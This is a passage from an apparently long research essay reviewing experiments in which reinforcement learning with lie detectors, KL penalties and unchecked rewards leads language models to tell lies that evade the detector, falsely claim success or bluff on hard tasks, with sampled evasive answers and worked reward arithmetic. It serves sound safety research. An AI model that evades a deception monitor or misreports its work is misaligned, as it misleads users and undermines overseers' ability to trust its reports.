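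The reward model doesn't need to reproduce the detector exactly. If it can tell one kind of lie apart from the rest, it will score that kind above truth when the detector catches fewer than 38% of them, because those lies then win most of their pairs. Suppose the detector catches 80% of lies overall but only 20% of those with an apologetic opening. Apologetic lies then win 61% of their pairs, and a reward model that learns the pattern should score them about 0.44 points above truth. With the KL coefficient at 0.1, Cundy and Gleave's default, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of an apologetic lie against the truth by about 80.

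The reward model is well suited to learning such patterns because it starts as a copy of the same Llama model that the detector reads. It is limited mainly by a shortage of examples. At a catch rate of 99%, it has fewer than 600 undetected lies to learn from, and the truthful response is still preferred to about a quarter of them.

To measure how well a reward model could recognise undetected lies, Cundy and Gleave trained a version on the actual scores instead of just the winner of each pair, as a stand-in for a more capable reward model. It recognised truthful answers almost perfectly at every catch rate. It recognised about 70% of undetected lies when the catch rate was around 60%, but only 55% at a catch rate of 70%, 35% at 88%, and almost none near 100%. Undetected lies become harder to recognise as the catch rate rises because there are fewer to learn from, and because "caught" becomes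 the safer prediction for any lie that is hard to classify.

This version also allows a fairly direct test of whether the reward model drives the policy's deception. Policies trained with this version stayed deceptive up to a higher catch rate than policies trained with the ordinary reward model. So better information about the labeller's scores led to more lying, as expected from the arithmetic.

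Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's recognition of lies fully explains the policy's deception. When the catch rate falls from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognises rises by about 60%, but the policy's deception rate almost quadruples. This may be because the incentive has a tipping point. Once the policy can produce some kind of lie that scores even slightly higher than the truth, a weak KL penalty lets training turn that small advantage into near-constant lying.

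### From the reward model to the policy

Hollinsworth and colleagues examine the ordinary reward model, which learns only from chosen and rejected answers. On a held-out set, they measure how often it gives a randomly chosen undetected lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. This measure is again an AUC. A value of 0.5 means that either answer is equally likely to score higher, and a value above 0.5 means that the undetected lie is more likely to. To keep the runs comparable, they count a lie as undetected if its probability of lying is below 0.999, whatever threshold the labelling used.

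Across training runs, this measure correlates positively with the share of the policy's answers that are undetected lies. The correlation is 0.73 to 0.94 for the various sizes of Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, and 0.52 to 0.87 for the Llama models. The measure falls as the catch rate rises. Hollinsworth and colleagues interpret these results as a causal chain in which a better detector weakens the reward model's preference for undetected lies, which in turn makes the policy more honest.

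The correlations are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it. The runs differ in their catch rates, so anything else that depends on the catch rate would also correlate with the policy's honesty. The reference model may be one such factor, because in these experiments it has learned from the labels too. Before reinforcement learning starts, the researchers train the original model on the chosen answers, some of which are lies (about 30% at a catch rate of 70%).

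It isn't clear how much the reference model learns from those lies. Cundy and Gleave judged that the original Llama 3.1 8B already gave deceptive answers to 22% of the test prompts, often because the prompt said that outsiders had forced the assistant to lie, or because the lie was innocuous. To their surprise, the rate after training on the chosen answers hardly depended on how many of those answers were lies. They suggest that a single pass over such noisy examples may be too little to learn the pattern. Using Cundy and Gleave's instructions for the AI judge, Hollinsworth and colleagues did find a rise, from 23.5% for the original model to 39% for a reference model trained at a catch rate of 70%. They used only 200 prompts, but a rise of that size is unlikely to be chance.

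A more deceptive reference model should produce a more deceptive policy, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. In the formula for the ideal policy, doubling the reference model's odds of telling a particular lie instead of the truth doubles the trained policy's odds, if the scores and the penalty stay the same.

To separate the two influences, Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted a regression to each of 14 groups of training runs. The regressions predicted how often the final policy told undetected lies from the reward model's preference for such lies and the reference model's own rate of telling them. Both were associated with more deception in every group. In 12 of the 14 groups, the researchers could not tell which had the larger effect. In the other two, the reward model's preference clearly had the larger effect, and the reference model's effect was too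 small to distinguish from zero.

"Could not tell" is a weak result here because one group had only five runs and another had nine. The regressions are also observational, as Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge. A model's size, for instance, might affect its reward model, its reference model and its final policy. They call the evidence suggestive of comparable effects, which seems right. The reward model's role has further support from Cundy and Gleave's test with the better-informed version, while the evidence for the reference model's role comes mostly from these regressions and the theory of the KL penalty.

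### What the simulated labeller takes for granted

The researchers assumed that the cheap labeller prefers undetected lies and set the scores at 2 for an undetected lie and 1 for truth, so the results show what training does with such labels, not how often real labellers produce them. In a blog post about their paper, Hollinsworth and colleagues describe a labeller who will "sometimes" rank a confident falsehood above an honest answer, but that isn't enough to create an incentive to deceive. If labellers picked undetected lies over truth 40% of the time, the best-fitting score for those lies would be 0.4 points below truth, and the policy would gain nothing by evading the detector. The users who preferred the more accurate of two answers 64% of the time would, on average, train a model towards accuracy. Training rewards deception only if labellers choose some recognisable kind of false answer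 more than half the time.

DolusChat also doesn't show who would make such choices. Its lies conflict with information in the prompt, so a labeller who reads the prompt can catch most of them. The AI judge that Cundy and Gleave used for evaluation agreed with their own verdict on 91 of the 100 answers they checked. They mention this as an obstacle to replacing the formula with an AI labeller, and suggest trying a smaller model that might be fooled. The simulated cheap labeller is closer to the chief financial officer in the app example, who sees the answer but not the log entry. An executive might plausibly rate the reassuring answer higher, but neither paper measured this.

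Fewer of the examples in real preference data would help a model learn to evade a detector. Every pair in DolusChat contains a truthful answer and a lie, so every label gives some information about how the labeller treats lies. If one answer in ten were a lie and developers paired answers at random, only 18% of pairs would contain one of each, and most of the rest would contain two honest answers. This should make it harder for a reward model to learn which lies go undetected, although a large developer could compensate with more data.

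Another simplification is that the rule sends each answer to a labeller separately. If the detector flags the truthful answer and misses the lie, the expert scores only the truthful answer, and the lie still wins 73% of the time. An expert who compared both answers would presumably choose the truthful one. The detector rarely makes both errors together when it gives few false alarms.

The scores don't depend on answer quality. A vague truth earns the same 1 point as a helpful one, and an undetected lie earns the same reward whether it is clumsy or skilful. Cundy and Gleave concede that this removes the usual reason for using cheap labellers. In their setting, a developer could simply train on the small set of expert labels. In practice, developers need many cheap labels to learn which honest answers are more useful, for example which ones solved the user's problem. The experiment therefore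 can't show whether a policy that gives up deception also becomes less helpful, or whether training it to be helpful would have kept it honest.

The detector may also do worse on lies that a model tells without being told to. Hollinsworth and colleagues had Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive answers to DolusChat prompts. Most of the deceptive answers followed instructions such as "Please be deceptive in your response", but some were spontaneous. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but at its normal threshold it flagged only 9% of the 271 spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of the 122 from a 70-billion-parameter model.

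If those figures carried over to real training data, a detector with a measured catch rate of 90% could leave nearly all of a model's spontaneous lies in the group that earns 2 points. Hollinsworth and colleagues are reluctant to call the detector broken, because these lies were subtle and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. In one, a logistics assistant tells a religious leader, in nearly the same words as the truthful version, that explosives disguised as religious artefacts got through its checks. An AI judge had classified this version as deceptive, so some of the detector's apparent misses may be the judge's mistakes.

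## What decides whether training finds the lies that pass

An undetected lie gets more reward than the truth at every catch rate below 100%, so a policy that fully maximised its reward would tell such lies whenever it could. Some of Cundy and Gleave's policies came close to doing this, while others stayed mostly honest. The KL penalty explains part of the difference, and much of the rest depends on how each algorithm searches for better answers.

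### How far the penalty lets a policy move

The ideal policy π* for training with a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward / beta). If Z is the sum of these products over all possible answers to a prompt, one can rewrite the training objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

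The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when the policy equals π*, so π* is the best possible policy. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude that penalised training moves the policy towards a fixed target. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know the formula for π* as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

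For a choice between lying and telling the truth, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds of lying by exp(gap / beta), where the gap is the lie's reward minus the truth's. Suppose the reference model lies 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), and every lie passes and gets 1 point more than the truth. With beta at 1, the odds grow by a factor of 2.7 and the optimal policy lies 23% of the time. With beta at 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 22,000.

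A detector changes this only if the penalty is fairly strong. The last column below assumes that the detector catches 90% of the reference model's lies and that a caught lie scores −1, as in Cundy and Gleave's labelling rule.

| Beta | Optimal share of lies if every lie passes | Optimal share of lies if one in ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 8% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

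With beta at 1 or 0.5, the detector brings lying below the reference model's 10%. With beta at 0.1, it makes almost no difference, because lies that pass the detector grow from 1% of answers to nearly all of them. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that a rare answer with a high reward can become common even when a strong penalty limits training to reweighting what the model already does.

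At the optimum, a lie that passes becomes more common than the truth if the reference model's odds of telling it are above exp(−1/beta). This threshold is about 1 in 22,000 when beta is 0.1 and 1 in 485 million when beta is 0.05. But each of Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs sampled only 150,000 answers, and a policy that tells a lie once in 485 million answers will almost certainly never tell it in a run of that length.

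### Why training can stop short of the optimum

Even a lie that does turn up in the samples may become rarer before it becomes common. Take the reference model from the last column of the table, with 90% truthful answers, 9% caught lies and 1% passing lies. The average score is 0.83. Suppose also that the policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each kind of answer. The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, then changes each logit in proportion to

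$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. The truth's logit rises by 0.9 × 0.17, or 0.153, and the passing lie's by only 0.01 × 1.17, or 0.012. The passing lie scores higher, but the truth is so much more common that it gains 13 times as much. Since the probabilities have to sum to 1, the passing lie's probability falls. It starts to recover only when the caught lies have become roughly as rare as the passing ones.

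Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call the severe form of this problem coverage collapse. They construct a single-prompt case in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. REINFORCE, on which PPO and GRPO are based, then makes that answer exponentially rare even though the average reward rises at every step. Training stalls on a long plateau, and the number of steps needed grows exponentially as the target policy gets closer to the best one. The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause the collapse. A KL penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy is also too weak to keep the best answer from becoming rare.

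This worst case was built to make the method fail, so it doesn't show how often ordinary runs stall. Huang and colleagues treat the stall as a defect because they have in mind tasks where the best-scoring answer is the one the developer wants. If the best-scoring answer is a lie that passes, the same stall stops the policy from learning to tell it.

As a remedy, they recommend resetting the reference model to the latest policy at intervals, as some developers already do. This would remove the accidental protection, because the penalty would then limit how far the policy moves in each round of training but not how far it moves in total. If each round reaches its own optimum, the odds of a passing lie grow by the same factor every time. In the example where every lie passes and beta is 1, the policy lies 23% of the time after one round, 45% after two and over 99.9% after ten. Those ten rounds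 end exactly where one round with beta at 0.1 would. A developer who resets the reference therefore can't tell from beta alone how far the policy may move.

### GRPO and DPO on the same labels

Cundy and Gleave trained policies from Llama 3.1 8B with both GRPO and DPO, keeping the reference model fixed and varying the catch rate of the detector used in labelling. With GRPO, the policies were mostly honest at high catch rates but changed sharply when the catch rate fell below roughly 70 to 75%, after which more than 85% of their answers were deceptive. The exact threshold is uncertain, and an appendix to the paper gives a figure nearer 60%. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the catch rate fell and stayed under 25% at realistic catch rates.

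Cundy and Gleave examined three of these policies more closely, on 100 prompts each. The third column below follows from the labelling rule.

| Algorithm | Catch rate in labelling | Pairs won by the lie | Lies among the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

In the second row, the truthful answer won 62% of the pairs, yet the policy trained on those pairs lied almost every time because it had learned which lies win comparisons.

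Cundy and Gleave sampled eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO scored each answer relative to the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains six truthful answers, one caught lie and one passing lie, and the reward model scores them as the labelling rule does, at 1, −1 and 2. The average is 0.875, so the advantages are about +0.16 for each truthful answer, −2.40 for the caught lie and +1.44 for the passing lie. The update makes the passing lie more probable, with an advantage nine times that of each truthful answer, and makes the caught lie less probable. The policy therefore learns from a direct comparison of two lies in answer to the same question.

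Most groups contain no passing lie at first. If 1% of the policy's answers are passing lies, only about 8% of groups of eight include any. In a group of seven truthful answers and one caught lie, each truthful answer gets an advantage of +0.38 and the lie gets −2.65, which trains the policy toward honesty. But if passing lies reach 10% of answers, 57% of groups include at least one. In a group of seven passing lies and one truthful answer, the truthful answer gets −2.65, the same as the caught lie above. This feedback may be why GRPO policies tend to end up either mostly honest or almost entirely deceptive.

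DPO gives the model no such feedback. It trains on one fixed pair of answers for each prompt, written by other models, and the model's own answers are never scored. To learn which lies pass, the model has to compare lies told in answer to different questions, where the subject and the user vary along with the wording. Cundy and Gleave suggest that models trained with DPO mostly don't learn this, and instead learn how often lies are preferred overall.

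The label shares support this only loosely. Cundy and Gleave compare DPO with a policy that lies at a rate equal to the share of pairs in which the lie is labelled the better response. They say this share falls from 73% when the detector catches no lies to 5% when it catches all of them. Correcting the 5% to 12% raises the expected rate for the DPO policy in the table from 17% to 23%, so its actual rate of 15% is further below the expected rate than they thought.

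DPO also isn't designed to copy the label shares. If it had to give every lie the same score and lies won 23% of pairs, the best-fitting score for a lie would be about 1.2 points below the score for the truth, and with beta at 0.1 the optimal policy would almost never lie. The remaining 15% probably has several causes. Training lasted only two passes through the data, the original Llama model already lied on 22% of the test prompts, and Cundy and Gleave's version of DPO includes a term that rewards imitating the chosen answers, some of which are lies.

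Cundy and Gleave reasonably attribute the gap between the two methods purely to the algorithms, since both start from the same labelled pairs. But the algorithms differ in more than sampling. GRPO also had a separately trained reward model and a small bonus for varied output, which encourages exploration. Running DPO on fresh answers from the policy, scored by the same reward model, would isolate the effect of sampling.

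Other research suggests that sampling would matter a good deal. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that policies trained on fixed data were better than policies trained on their own samples at telling which of two answers people prefer, but worse at writing preferred answers. Neither the quality nor the coverage of the fixed data convincingly explained the gap by itself, and the gap persisted with a different kind of loss function and with larger policies. That fits Cundy and Gleave's account, because a DPO policy might recognise that an evasive lie would be preferred over the other answer and still not tell one.

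### What the learned lies look like

GRPO policies were very likely to evade the detector used in their training. Those trained at low catch rates were worse at evading it when its threshold was stricter, presumably because they had only needed to get past a lenient one.

Of the three policies in the table, the honest GRPO policy gave answers that scored much like the truthful answers in DolusChat. Almost all the deceptive policy's answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored far above truthful answers, so a developer could catch a good number by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. This wouldn't work as well for the DPO policy, because its scores were also raised even though 85% of its answers were true. A lower threshold would therefore flag many honest answers.

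In a talk about the experiments, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy (2025) warns that a developer could end up worse off, with a model that still deceives and has also learned to evade the detector. The scores suggest that the detector would lose much, but not all, of its value as a monitor.

Three answers sampled from a GRPO policy, trained with the detector's threshold set to flag 0.1% of truthful answers, show what evasion can look like. All three respond to the virtual museum visitor who asks whether anyone has independently verified the invented environmental achievement. In the first, the policy claims that the exhibit uses verified data and needs no further checks, and the detector gives the answer a 12% probability of being a lie. In the second, it says that the exhibit draws on public reports and requires no independent verification, which scores 0.06%.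 In the third, it admits that nobody has audited the claims but presents them as the company's published goals, when the company isn't pursuing them. That answer scores 0.0002%, and Cundy and Gleave class it as a partial truth. The lie in the dataset scores above 99.99%.

At least for this question, then, the lies that pass most easily also contain the most truth. The visitor who reads the third answer learns what she asked about but still gets a false impression of the company. An AI judge that labels every answer "truthful" or "deceptive" counts this answer the same as a flat denial, so a high deception rate doesn't measure how much a user would be misled.

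### Changing the strength of the penalty

All the results in the table come from runs that used the default beta of 0.1 or its DPO counterpart. Cundy and Gleave also varied beta in GRPO at two detector settings. At a catch rate of about 68%, about 90% of the policy's answers were undetected lies when beta was below 0.05, and higher values of beta made the policy more honest. At a catch rate of about 91%, changing beta made much less difference.

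They explain the honesty differently in each case. At the lower catch rate, the reward model has learned to score some lies above the truth, but a strong penalty stops the policy from moving far enough to exploit this. At the higher rate, the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to recognise them. The training pairs contain about 5,300, compared with 18,700 at a catch rate of 68%.

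The formula for the optimum makes both explanations plausible. A weaker penalty (a lower beta) only amplifies whatever gap the reward model puts between the scores of lies and truth. If the reward model scores every lie below the truth, lowering beta makes the optimal policy more honest, so a weak penalty is dangerous only if the reward model has learned which lies pass. The second kind of honesty, which depends on the reward model not having learned this, is less secure than it looks, because more data or a more capable reward model could remove it without any change to the detector.

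Very weak penalties also made the policy repeat the same phrasing from prompt to prompt. GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis explains why. With beta at 0.001, a reward difference of a hundredth of a point between two phrasings multiplies their odds by about 22,000, so the target distribution contains effectively one answer. A developer would notice such repetition quickly. The default beta of 0.1 is more worrying because the answers were varied and fluent, yet the policy trained at a catch rate of 57% still lied 93% of the time.

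Cundy and Gleave report that beta made no significant difference for DPO and that deception stayed below 10% even with an extremely weak penalty. They conclude that DPO stays relatively truthful regardless of the penalty. But they ran this test at a catch rate of about 90%, where beta hardly affected GRPO either. Testing DPO at a 68% catch rate would better show whether it can do without the penalty.

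### Weak penalties in current training

Cundy and Gleave doubt that a penalty as strong as theirs is practical for the largest models, since developers of reasoning models use ever lower values of beta. Recent papers partly support this. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets beta to 0, arguing that the penalty limits the exploration a model needs to find new ways of reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength depends on the domain, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. But the penalty is still in use. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that when it was removed from the training of a trillion-parameter reasoning model, training collapsed, because the software that generated answers and the software that updated the model assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same answers.

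Mathematics is also where a weak penalty should do the least harm of this kind, because a program checks the final result and there is no labeller to mislead about it. But the program usually checks nothing else, so a model can still misdescribe a failed attempt and get the same reward.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested what happens to a model's honesty when the reward doesn't depend on it. They used an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target. They first taught a small Qwen model to admit when its attempt had failed, then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only success and using no KL penalty. They repeated the procedure 20 times, changing only the random seed. The models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems. Their rate of admitting failure varied far more, from 26% to 90%, and they falsely claimed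 success in 9% to 28% of their failures. On average, admissions hardly declined, and half the runs ended above the starting rate. Training rewarded neither admissions nor lies, so the models' honesty could drift, and differences as small as the order of floating-point arithmetic could change where a run ended up.

Feng and colleagues then added a penalty with beta at 0.04, applied only to failed answers in the correct format. It halved the standard deviation between runs, though the models solved somewhat fewer problems. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, it also reduced false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures, and silence about a failure from 21% to 2%. These results, from a task without simulated labellers, support the view that the penalty can preserve honest habits. The evidence is limited to one pair of tasks and small models, and some other model families that the team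 tried varied much less.

Cundy and Gleave ran each setting with at least two random seeds, which is few if identical procedures can produce such different levels of honesty. The contrast between 8% and 93% is still too large to dismiss as chance, especially since neighbouring catch rates show the same pattern, but the catch rate at which the switch occurs could easily change with more runs.

A penalty preserves the reference model's dishonest habits as well as its honest ones. In the example where every lie passes and beta is 0.5, raising the reference model's rate of lying from 10% to 40% would raise the optimal policy's rate from 45% to 83%. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend strong regularisation to a reference model that is known to be honest.

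Cundy and Gleave's values of beta don't transfer directly to other training setups. Only the ratio of reward to beta affects the optimum, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta. Cundy and Gleave subtract the penalty from the score before computing advantages, whereas the original GRPO adds it to the loss after rescaling each group's scores. A beta of 0.04 in one system may therefore restrain the policy more than a beta of 0.1 in another. Comparing how far each trained policy has moved from its reference model is more useful than comparing betas.

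DPO's relative honesty may not carry over to current practice either. Many developers now run it in rounds, sampling new pairs from the latest policy each time. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, with enough samples per round, this moves the policy quickly toward the optimum, because each improved policy produces more informative pairs for the next round. This helps when the labels favour good answers, but if they favour lies that pass, the new pairs would contain more and more of the policy's own attempts at such lies, giving training the information that fixed pairs lacked.

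## Why difficult tasks make false claims pay

In DolusChat, telling the truth takes no skill, because the facts are in the prompt. On harder tasks, an honest answer can require work that may fail. A model may look for a bug in a program and not find it, but it can claim that the program has no bugs without doing any work. If nobody checks that claim, it earns the same reward whether or not it is true.

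Suppose the unchecked claim always earns b. An honest attempt earns r if it succeeds, which happens with probability p, and nothing if it fails. The attempt earns pr on average, so it is worth more than the false claim only if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

Suppose a false claim earns a reward of b = 0.6 and a successful attempt earns r = 0.831. A model whose attempts succeed 77% of the time earns 0.64 on average by trying, which is 1.07 times the reward for the false claim. On a harder task where 66% of its attempts succeed, trying earns only 0.55, or 0.92 times the reward for the false claim, so the model does better by making the false claim. The rewards are the same on both tasks, so a developer who tried them only on the easier one would see no reason to worry.

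### Programs with hidden bugs

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested whether this ratio predicts what reinforcement learning does to a model. In their code task, the model reads a short Python function and a description of what it should do, then answers "correct" or "buggy". "Correct" gets a reward of 0.3 without any check. "Buggy" gets a reward of r only if the model also gives a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. A program checks the counterexample by running the function and a reference solution on it.

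Half of the functions are right, and the other half are copies with one small bug. For example, a function that should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression multiplies the step by n − 2 instead of n − 1. With a first term of 1 and a step of 2, it returns 7 for the fifth term, not 9. The answer "correct" earns 0.3 for either version, and Bottman and Oblomkov call that answer a bluff when the function is buggy.

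They trained two small open models, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, on this task. Most of their runs used a logic puzzle written in Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to say whether a goal follows from the rules. It earned 0.6 for saying that the goal follows, even without a valid proof. It earned r for saying that the goal doesn't follow, but only if it gave a complete list of everything that does. The third task was school mathematics, where a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer "I don't know".

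For code, they measured honesty as the share of buggy functions that the model called buggy, and for Datalog, as the share of unprovable goals that it called unprovable. They counted a run as collapsed if this share ended at 20% or less, and as surviving if it ended at 60% or more. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed.

The worked example above uses the actual rewards from some of the Datalog runs. When proofs were two levels deep (a ratio of 1.07), two runs ended 94% and 96% honest. When proofs were three levels deep (a ratio of 0.92), three runs ended between 20% and 47% honest. The starting models differed a little, because the one for the harder puzzles had more preparatory training, but this is still good evidence that the same rewards can lead a model to be honest on one task and bluff on a harder one. A classifier reading the models' activations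 could still tell the puzzles apart, so the models had not simply lost that ability.

The code runs also show what happened to the bug-free functions. These are the results after 100 training steps, except for Phi at 1.25, which trained for 200.

| Ratio pr/b | Coder: buggy called buggy | Coder: correct called correct | Phi: buggy called buggy | Phi: correct called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
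| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

A run that hasn't collapsed may still be dishonest. At a ratio of 1.25, the coder labeled at most 1% of buggy functions as buggy from step 20 to step 60, and only then began to recover. If training had stopped at step 60, this run would have been a counterexample to the main result. Each code setting also had only one run.

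The position of the line also depends on the version of GRPO. Bottman and Oblomkov leave out the original method's division by the group's standard deviation. They calculated but did not test that including it would move the line for the two-level puzzles from 1 down to about 0.77. Groups in which every attempt succeeds have a small spread, so dividing by it would give them a larger push toward honesty.

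### How practice can rescue honesty

The simple rule treats p as fixed, but a model that keeps making honest attempts may get better at them. In the two-level puzzles with r at 0.737, the ratio starts at 0.95, so bluffing earns slightly more reward at first. Honest attempts earn more once their success rate passes 0.6/0.737, or 81%. In all four runs with these rewards, honesty first fell to between 6% and 48%. Meanwhile, the success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, and the runs ended 68% to 85% honest.

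To test whether the improvement caused the recovery, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that gave reward r to a random 77% of honest verdicts, whether or not the supporting list was valid. The average reward was the same as the checker's at the start, but better attempts received nothing extra. All four lottery runs ended at most 1% honest. Across all nine pairs of checked and lottery runs, including those at other ratios below 1, honesty collapsed in every lottery run but survived in five of the checked runs.

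The comparison is well designed because the two reward schemes differ only in whether they reward improvement. Attempting only easy puzzles, which could also have raised a model's success rate, accounted for only about 1 point of a 12-point difference at the end of training.

The rescue works only near the line. With the ratio at 0.80, honesty had fallen to 1% or 2% by step 40, so few honest attempts were left to improve. Bottman and Oblomkov call this competition a race, and chance can decide it when the ratio is just below the line. At 0.93, honesty survived in one of the two runs checked.

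### The pull of the correct programs

The simple rule also leaves out the functions that have no bug. There "correct" is the right answer and "buggy" earns nothing, so training pushes the model toward "correct". This push carries over to buggy functions, because an update that makes a verdict more likely on one function makes it more likely on others too. Bottman and Oblomkov derive an approximate condition for a training step to increase honesty:

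$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is a success rate that gives more weight to a function if the model's answers about it still vary between "correct" and "buggy". The term $\kappa$ measures how strongly the correct functions pull on the model compared with the push from the buggy ones. For the coder, $\kappa$ started at about 0.92. In terms of the ordinary success rate, the ratio had to be about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the first step.

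The pull fades during training. Once the model calls a correct function "correct" in all eight of its sampled answers, the answers all earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. This explains why the coder trained at a ratio of 1.25 fell almost to zero and then began to recover. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained it at the same ratio on buggy functions alone, it called 92% of them buggy after ten steps, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But after 30 steps it also called every correct function buggy.

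Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily does similar damage. At a ratio of 3, the coder recognised only 45% of correct functions and Phi only 52%. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to the same carry-over in the other direction, since the push toward "buggy" is now the stronger one. From measurements on the starting models, they estimate that this begins at a ratio of about 2.2.

The rewards alone also favour false alarms when the model is unsure. If it thinks a function has a bug with probability q, answering "buggy" earns qpr on average, which is more than b whenever q exceeds b/(pr). At a ratio of 3, "buggy" has the higher expected reward whenever q is above one third. At a ratio of 2, the threshold is one half, which suits a test set where half the functions are buggy. The coder's overall accuracy fits this pattern, at 73% before training, 76.5% after training at a ratio of 2, and 69%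 after training at 3.

### Paying generously, then cutting

If practice raises p, a developer can give honest attempts a large reward until the model improves and then reduce it. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend reducing the reward once the model's current success rate puts the new ratio above 1.

On the two-level puzzles, the researchers trained a model for 100 steps at a generous ratio of 3, then cut r to 0.737. By then the model's success rate was 87%, so the new ratio was 1.06, and the model stayed 89% to 99% honest for another 100 steps. On the three-level puzzles, the generous phase rewarded only answers with valid proofs or lists, and it raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. With r then set to 0.831, three runs ended 78% to 82% honest. Without the generous phase, the same rewards had produced 20% to 47% honesty.

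One practical weakness of the schedule is that the Datalog puzzles didn't need it. Both verdicts on a puzzle can come with a certificate, so a developer can give unproved claims no reward, and the models trained that way stayed at least 90% honest. Code is different because no counterexample can show that a function is correct. Bottman and Oblomkov did not try the schedule on code, where a generous phase at a ratio of 3 would teach the model to report bugs that don't exist.

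### Grading that rewards guessing

Many tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that "I don't know" is never the highest-scoring response on such tests, however uncertain the model is. Even a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

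In the code task, a false claim was certain to earn reward, while an honest attempt might fail. Here, admitting to not knowing the answer always earns zero reward, so any guess with a chance of being rewarded is better. Harder questions again produce more false claims, because more of the answers are guesses.

MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI’s New Research Blames Industry Benchmarks for AI Hallucinations* reproduces an OpenAI comparison that shows how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time, wrong 26%, and declined to answer the rest. If only accuracy counts, o4-mini ranks higher. But if a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

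Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If t is 90%, a mistake loses 9 points, so an answer that is right with probability p scores p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 90%.

Later experiments suggest that models don't simply follow such a rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. With t at 75%, telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising t from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the models responded much more to the wording than to the stakes. Larger models may do better, since Moon reports that four frontier models in Kalai's later tests abstained more as t rose.

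Penalizing mistakes during training carries the opposite risk. In Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics runs, the model answered about 70% of problems correctly before training. When trained with a penalty of about 9.4 points per mistake, it learned to say "I don't know" on at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain that if answering every question loses points on average, training can lower a model's general tendency to answer, even on questions it can solve. As answers become rare, the reward loses influence on that tendency, and the pull of the KL penalty weakens by the same factor. Che and colleagues recommend making the model always answer and state its confidence during training, then withholding low-confidence answers only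 afterward. Moderate rewards for abstaining may also be enough. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

People may not want a model that abstains often. InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter who objected to GPT-5-thinking-mini's abstention rate, saying "Nobody would use something that did that". If labellers feel the same way, their labels will favour a confident guess over an honest "I don't know", much as the benchmarks do.

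### From an unchecked claim to a cheap labeller

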